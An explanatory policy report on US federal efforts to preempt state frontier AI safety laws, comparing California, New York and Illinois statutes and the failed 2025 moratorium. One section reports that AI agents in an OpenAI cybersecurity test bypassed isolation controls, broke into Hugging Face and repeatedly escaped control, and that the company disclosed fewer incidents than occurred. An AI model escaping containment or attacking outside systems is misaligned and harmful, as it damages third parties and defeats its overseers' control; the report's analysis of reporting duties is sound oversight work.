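# US federal preemption of state AI safety laws and the credibility of US commitments on AI risk

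## How authority over AI risk is divided in the United States

No single body in the United States is responsible for AI safety. State legislatures have passed the main binding safety laws for the most capable AI models. Since 2025, the president and some members of Congress have tried to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. Their main argument is that one national policy would burden the industry less than fifty state policies. The dispute is mostly domestic, but it also matters to other governments. The leading developers work in the United States and their models could do harm anywhere, so other governments may want a promise that the country will limit the danger.

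A government that receives a US commitment on AI risk needs to know who made it, who can enforce it against the companies, and who can undo it. In the United States these are often different people, while in a country where one leader controls the whole state, one person may do all three. President Trump made a similar comparison in December 2025, when he signed an order against state AI laws. LAist quoted him in *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* as saying, "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi."

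### Terms, and three questions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models. Several laws identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such a model causes mass death or very large damage. Each statute sets its own figures for deaths and damage. A risk ceiling is an agreed upper limit on the catastrophic risk that a developer or country may impose.

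Anyone to whom the United States promises a limit on AI risk has three questions to settle. The first is whether the person making the promise can legally bind the country or speaks only for the current administration. The second is whether anyone can inspect developers and fine or stop one that exceeds the limit. The third is how easily a later president, Congress, court or state legislature could reverse the promise.

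Any of these can exist without the others. A president can announce a limit without having a statute to punish developers who exceed it. California can fine developers under its own law but cannot make a treaty. An act of Congress might do well on all of them, but Congress has not passed one.

### Who holds which powers

Congress may legislate only under powers that the Constitution lists. The most useful one for AI is the power to regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court has placed some limits on that power (Congressional Research Service, 2018), but they would probably matter little for a model sold nationwide. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours federal oversight of AI, calls Congress the only branch with authority for broad preemption. The Senate also has a role in foreign commitments, because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. So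 far Congress has used little of this power on AI. In July 2025 the Senate almost unanimously rejected a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress then left preemption out of the annual defence bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). A bipartisan House draft of 4 June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late September the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned consumers' electricity costs, News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

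The president commands the executive branch, negotiates with other countries, and signs or vetoes bills. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can issue one without a vote, and a successor can cancel it the same way, as President Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on the first day of his second term. The president can also ask Congress for a law, as the White House did on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework for AI. Morgan Lewis pointed out in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) that the framework does not itself change the law.

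Federal agencies have only the powers that statutes give them. Within those powers, an agency can issue regulations that displace state law as fully as an act of Congress would. Congress has passed no statute dedicated to frontier models, so agencies rely on older or more general powers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. The Justice Department can sue states, and on 9 January 2026 it set up a task force to challenge their AI laws. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the Justice Department was the only agency to meet the 11 March deadline in the president's December order.

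Courts decide whether a federal rule displaces a state one, and whether either government has exceeded its constitutional authority, but only once somebody sues. In preemption cases, the Supreme Court looks mainly to Congress's purpose. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes a presumption that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. It also shows that the Court has applied the presumption in some cases and ignored it in others, which makes results hard to forecast. Federal judges tend to favour federal interests and often dismiss objections based on states' rights, according to SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown three scenario model to federalism conflicts*.

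States have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare, called the police power, so they do not need the Constitution to list what they may regulate. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counted more than 149 key AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019, under governments of both parties. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, which are statutes aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. A state's rules can also reach companies based elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law restricting pork sales against a challenge that it interfered with interstate commerce. A critic of the president's order cites this precedent in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump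 Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). The Constitution does bar states from making treaties.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must follow it even when it conflicts with their own state's law. Federal law can displace state law in several ways, which Adkins and colleagues illustrate with examples from ordinary industries.

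Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly overrides state law in the text of a statute. In 1978 Congress largely deregulated domestic air travel and, to stop states from regulating it again, barred them from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Supreme Court later stopped states from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertised fares.

Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have left no room for the states. The registration of foreigners is one such field. In 1941 the Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state and carry a state card. In 2012 it struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break the federal registration rule. Once Congress has occupied a field,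 a state may not even copy federal law. Courts are slow to infer field preemption, and a long and detailed federal scheme is not enough to justify it.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law if it is impossible to comply with both. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbade the sale of those with less than 8 percent, no seller could obey both. Federal law can also override a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply with both. Some current justices distrust this second kind of conflict preemption because it invites judges to look for purposes outside the statute's text, but theirs is still a minority view.

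The wording of an express preemption clause in a federal AI bill would strongly affect how much state law it displaces. A clause that preempts state laws "related to" a subject is broad. The railway safety statute displaces a state rule only when there is a federal rule "covering" the same subject, and the Supreme Court reads that word narrowly. In a case about a collision at a level crossing, federal speed limits preempted the claim that the train was going too fast, but the claim that the warning devices were inadequate could proceed. A state frontier AI law contains several separate duties, so a narrow clause could preempt some and leave others in force.

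Preemption also varies in strength. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The federal statute on hazardous waste, for example, expressly allows states to impose more stringent requirements. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. In meat inspection, for example, states may not impose requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

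A federal rule can set a ceiling on state requirements even if Congress did not write one. In 2000, the Supreme Court blocked a state negligence claim over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. In 2011, it allowed a similar claim about rear seatbelts. Regulators had given carmakers a choice there too, but the Court did not think that preserving it was an important aim of the rule. Companies and states may therefore not know whether a federal rule is a ceiling until a court decides.

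A federal ceiling limits how strict a state's AI laws may be, whereas a risk ceiling limits how much danger a developer may create. Congress can pair a federal ceiling with a demanding federal rule, a weak one, or none at all, as in a bare moratorium. With a weak rule or none, preemption would remove the states' means of limiting risk without replacing them with anything comparable.

### Two limits on Washington

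An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties supreme over state law, and an executive order, which is a president's instruction to officials, is none of these. Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the December 2025 order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The Brennan Center explains that the Justice Department also cannot sue a state for disobeying the order, because an executive order creates no right to sue. The department must instead show that the state law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Ropes & Gray expected the department's likely theories to meet significant obstacles in court.

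An executive order generally cannot preempt state law, and politicians of both parties agree on this. *Can an Executive Order Preempt State AI Regulation?*, from the Center for the Study of Federalism, quotes Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, as saying that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, told the press that such an order "cannot create law", according to Government Technology. A president can preempt state law when using a power that a statute or the Constitution already grants, as in some agreements with foreign governments, but not on the basis of a general preference for lighter regulation.

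The other limit is that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state governments to regulate them on its behalf. This is called the anti-commandeering rule. The Supreme Court first applied it in 1992, to a federal law that required states either to take ownership of radioactive waste or to regulate it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court extended the rule from legislatures to officials, freeing local police from a federal duty to run background checks on handgun buyers.

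Both of those laws required states to do something. The federal statute in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018) instead prohibited states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey repealed part of its own ban on betting, the sports leagues sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state. The majority called the distinction between commands and prohibitions "empty". Justice Alito wrote, "It is as if federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers." The Court reasoned, among other things, that voters should know which government to blame for a rule, and that Congress should not be able to pass the costs of its programmes on to the states.

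Under *Murphy*, a valid preemption clause must also rest on one of Congress's listed powers and be best read as regulating private actors. The airline clause meets this test, although it is addressed to states, because it gives airlines a right to do business free of state rules on fares. A moratorium on state AI laws would be easier to defend in court if Congress framed it as a right of developers than if it simply told legislatures to stop legislating.

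Congress has lawful ways to enlist the states. It can offer them a choice between running a federal programme themselves and letting a federal agency run it, as it did with surface coal mining. It can also attach conditions to federal money, within limits. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down one such condition, holding that Congress could not threaten to end a state's Medicaid funding, a substantial part of its budget, for refusing to expand the programme (Constitution Annotated, *Tenth Amendment*, 2022).

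This division of authority mainly affects the federal government's capacity to deliver on a risk ceiling. California has officials who enforce its frontier AI law, but the federal government could not order them to enforce an international commitment. It would need its own inspectors and penalties, or help from willing states. If it had already preempted the state laws, those states would have less enforcement capacity to offer.

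### Timeline, May 2025 to December 2026

- 22 May 2025: The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate strips out the moratorium by a nearly unanimous vote.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts its frontier law, SB 53.
- 17 November 2025: News breaks of a House plan to put preemption in the defence bill, Alvarez (2025) notes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.
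- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York enacts its frontier law, the RAISE Act.
- 9 January 2026: The Justice Department sets up its AI Litigation Task Force.
- 20 March 2026: The White House sends Congress a legislative framework for preemption.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act.
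- July 2026: Illinois enacts its frontier law, SB 315.
- 6 December 2026: Congress has still passed neither a frontier statute nor a general preemption of state AI laws.

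## What the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws require

The three frontier laws are close copies of one another. California enacted SB 53 first, in September 2025. New York then replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315 follows "the same structural template", in the words of Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state. No state has set a limit on how much catastrophic risk a developer may create.

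### Who and what the laws cover

The central definitions are almost identical in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three apply a threshold of 10^26 operations to general-purpose models. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by modifying a model that began below it.

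Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model they release, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law doesn't cover companies that only use other firms' models or build applications on them. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

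Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
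- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, so a lawful, federally ordered military use of AI is not a catastrophic risk under any of these statutes. It also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### What developers must do

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles models that might circumvent oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

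The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. No official has to approve the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related material if they describe and justify the redactions.

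Developers do not need to produce a transparency report for a model until they give it to outsiders to use. Large developers must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the dangers of using models internally, by default every three months. A California developer can set a different reasonable schedule itself, while one in New York or Illinois needs the state's agreement.

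The main differences are in dates, deadlines and verification.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
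| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
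| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly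 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text has no such requirement.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the statute and its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to federal securities law, which mainly requires companies to disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them.

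California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job does not include this work must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees may report a substantial danger to the public, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees. Illinois adopted California's definition of a protected employee but not its rule on the burden of proof.

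### How much risk the laws allow

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how large a harm must be before the laws treat it as catastrophic. A risk ceiling would also need to limit how likely such a harm may be, but the laws use the phrase "foreseeable and material" instead of a numerical limit.

Each developer instead sets its own threshold. Suppose one company releases models only if it estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at below one in 100,000, while another accepts one in 1,000. Both can comply, although the second accepts a hundred times as much risk. A third company could define its threshold by what a model can do, without using probabilities. The state can act if a company breaks its own rule, because all three laws make failing to comply with the framework a violation. The state can also act if a company misleads the public about its compliance, unless the statement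 was reasonable and made in good faith.

This gives a developer a reason to write cautiously, because a precise promise is easier to break than a general one, and easier for an attorney general to prove broken. A developer can also weaken an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification in time. None of the statutes lets the state reject the justification.

None of the three laws forbids releasing a model because it is too dangerous. The closest provision is the registration rule in New York and Illinois, under which a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. Operating without a statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

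The main penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for the large category, and far less for the leading developers, whose revenue runs to tens of billions. Publicity and lawsuits under other laws may deter developers more.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of weapon or autonomous criminal conduct. The bill also had a different threshold for coverage, applying to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, according to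 Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

Courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness, so they could have applied "unreasonable risk" even though it, too, sets no numerical limit. The clause would have let the attorney general argue that a release was too dangerous even if it met the developer's own threshold. It would therefore have given New York a kind of risk ceiling, set by courts case by case.

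Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a follow-up amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Section 2 of the amendment replaced the entire original article with one that omits the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the ban may have been in force for about a week in March.

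California had already abandoned a stricter approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier bill, in 2024 and then convened experts to propose another framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The narrower SB 53 passed the state senate 37–0. The laws that survived in both states rely on disclosure.

### Would developers have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

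In July 2026, during internal testing, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's SB 53 was the only frontier law in force at the time, so the New York and Illinois laws do not apply. However, they define a reportable incident the same way, so the case also shows how they would treat a similar one in 2027.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

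1. **Access to model weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. Nobody has reported an injury from the break-in.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Hugging Face said that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is well short of 50 casualties, and nothing suggests $1 billion in damage.
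3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again there was no reported injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

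Only the deception category leaves real doubt. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, but a model can bypass a control without deceiving anyone. The exception for evaluations designed to make a model subvert its developer's own controls may not apply. The models were in a cybersecurity evaluation, but a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed for that purpose, and KQED reported that OpenAI had told them to hack but not to break into another company. It is also debatable whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The damage was modest, but the agents showed that they could attack an outside company without being told to.

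The Institute for Law & AI concluded that whether OpenAI had a duty to report "seems far from clear". California's Office of Emergency Services leaned towards a narrow reading when its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. The more natural reading is probably that OpenAI had no duty to report, although a court could decide otherwise if evidence showed that the agents had deceived their monitors.

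If the incident did qualify, OpenAI owed a report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The period runs from the developer's discovery, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so the deadline was 5 August at the latest. The 24-hour rule would have applied only if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

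If the other laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report a qualifying incident by 24 July at the latest, to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released. New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not have covered the unreleased model.

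SB 53 also requires OpenAI's safety framework to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. If the framework promised monitoring that OpenAI did not carry out, that failure could be a violation even though OpenAI had no clear duty to report the incident.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, but mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two bodies of law, neither of which is SB 53.

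One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. On this theory, OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

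According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about them. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has published since July.

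The choice of law affects what California can win. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the attorney general is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties, and outside its whistleblower chapter the act gives no express power to stop an unsafe experiment.

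### Are the laws too weak?

The most common criticism is that a developer can comply by doing very little. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each required topic but sets no minimum standard for the approach. A developer whose framework accurately described weak safeguards would meet the central duty by following it. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic. The state's new office may also add reporting requirements by regulation.

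Another criticism is that California has no regular means of checking what companies tell it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case partly supports this prediction. Mission Local reported that the details were published by OpenAI itself and by outside investigators who had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew. Bonta needed a subpoena to learn more.

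Supporters of a lighter approach reply that nobody yet knows the right safety standard for frontier models. A legislature that fixed one now might choose a poor measure and then be slow to change it. Disclosure lets officials compare methods and learn from failures before setting a standard. It also turns voluntary promises, which a company could drop without penalty, into legal duties. SB 53's findings favour targeted rules that spare smaller companies, and Newsom called for "well-balanced AI policies" when he signed it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* records. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

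The case for learning from incidents is reasonable, but it depends on officials hearing about them. Three of the four reportable categories require actual harm, so a serious near miss can go unreported. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California was wrong to narrow its approach, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

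### Deferring to federal rules

All three laws let a developer satisfy some state duties by following federal rules instead. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Doing so satisfies California's incident-reporting rules but none of its other requirements. New York has the same arrangement, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it sends one to federal authorities.

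Illinois gives developers broader credit for following federal rules, but on stricter conditions. Its agency must designate suitable federal rules, and a developer that follows them complies with the whole Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A federal rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a rule based on self-reporting would not qualify.

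Under these clauses, unlike under preemption, the state decides whether a federal rule is good enough and can withdraw its approval if the rule weakens. The state can also still enforce its law, because a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it has violated state law. Federal guidance, which the federal government usually cannot enforce by itself, could therefore bind developers that opt in. If the federal government ever put an international agreement on incident reporting into such guidance, state attorneys general could help enforce it without a federal order.

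The clauses do not protect these laws from Congress, however. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The House's draft Great American AI Act borrows from these laws but would preempt state rules, and the executive branch is attacking state AI laws by other means.

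## The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress rejected in 2025

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, first through a budget bill and then through the annual defence bill. Neither attempt included a federal safety rule to replace the state ones. Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies treated the first attempt as their top priority, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

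### The House's ten-year ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text for the budget bill late on Sunday 11 May 2025 and took it up two days later, as Nextgov reported in *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). Before the full House voted, Republicans narrowed the ban on state AI regulation to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted criminal laws. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

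The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) passed a version that barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term was very broad, covering any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still pass AI laws. However, they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce.

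The ban had two main exceptions. States could enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, for example by speeding up permits, as long as they put no special burden on AI. The bill joined these conditions with "and", so an ordinary consumer protection law did not qualify for the second exception unless its main purpose was to promote AI. A court might still have upheld such a law by finding that it did not regulate AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that judges might resolve ambiguities that way because of the presumption against preemption.

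Estimates of how many existing laws the ban would have blocked varied with what people counted as an AI law. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number at nearly 100. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200, including rules on deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Cantwell's list included rules on how state agencies buy and use AI. The ban would probably have been hardest to defend in court when applied to rules of that kind, because *Murphy* requires a preemption clause to regulate private actors, and a state's rules for its own purchases mainly govern the state.

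No state had enacted a frontier law by then, but the ban also covered future laws. The frontier laws enacted since impose documentation duties and civil penalties, so neither exception would have covered them. If the ban had still been in the budget bill when President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 until July 2035, and no federal limit on catastrophic risk would have replaced it.

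### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation bills, which change spending and taxes to meet the targets in a budget plan, don't need those 60 votes because debate on them has a fixed limit.

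The Byrd rule restricts what such a bill may contain. Any senator may object that a provision is extraneous to the budget, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. If the objection succeeds, the Senate drops the provision and continues with the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The House has no such rule, so it could pass a ban on state AI laws that the Senate might have to remove.

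Two of the rule's six tests mattered here. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, or the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money, and its effect on the budget must be more than "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The House's ban looked likely to fail these tests, because forbidding California to enforce a law does not in itself cost or save the Treasury anything. The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with AI, but the ban did not depend on that money.

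The form of a provision can determine whether it passes these tests. In 2015 the parliamentarian advised that a reconciliation bill could not repeal the legal requirement to have health insurance. Repealing it together with the matching requirement on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian thought the policy change far outweighed the savings. Senators instead cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero, and the parliamentarian accepted this, although some argued it amounted to the same policy.

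Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also turned the ban on state AI laws into a condition of federal funding. His committee attached it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that helps states extend internet service to places without good connections. To receive the money, a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

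The committee's first text, released on 5 June, would have withheld broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). Alvarez thinks the ban was tied so loosely to the subsidies that it would have bound every state anyway. On 25 June the committee released a revised text, which tied the ban more closely to the subsidies, added $500 million to BEAD and renamed the ban a "temporary pause". The parliamentarian initially approved it.

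Senators then argued about which money was at stake. Cruz described the pause as a voluntary condition on the new $500 million. But the draft applied the condition to money available under "this section", which in context meant the whole BEAD statute, as the Center for American Progress argued in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million federal allotment that it had not yet passed on to the companies that would build the networks. On Cantwell's reading, Utah could not do so until it certified that it complied with the pause, even if it wanted none of the new money.

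This was an opponent's interpretation, but the wording supported it, and so did a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". An optional grant could do that only if every state accepted it. On 26 June Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the text might break the rules after all and should be rewritten. A new draft the next day fixed nearly all the clauses that the Center for American Progress had criticised.

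### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the pause would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. In late June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a weaker version. The text, which Blackburn's office published as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that took some of the new $500 million. It also protected general laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness.

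| | House bill, 22 May | Senate text, 25 June | Cruz–Blackburn text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| States covered | All | Those receiving BEAD money | Those taking some of the new $500 million |
| Money at stake | None | $500 million according to Cruz, up to $42.45 billion according to critics | The new $500 million, and possibly other BEAD grants to a state that took it |
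| Separate exception for criminal laws | Yes | No | No |

The draft protected general laws only if they covered AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase it did not define. An AI company could have argued that a strict child-safety law failed this test. A state that took the money could not have enforced a frontier AI law, because such a law would not have counted as general.

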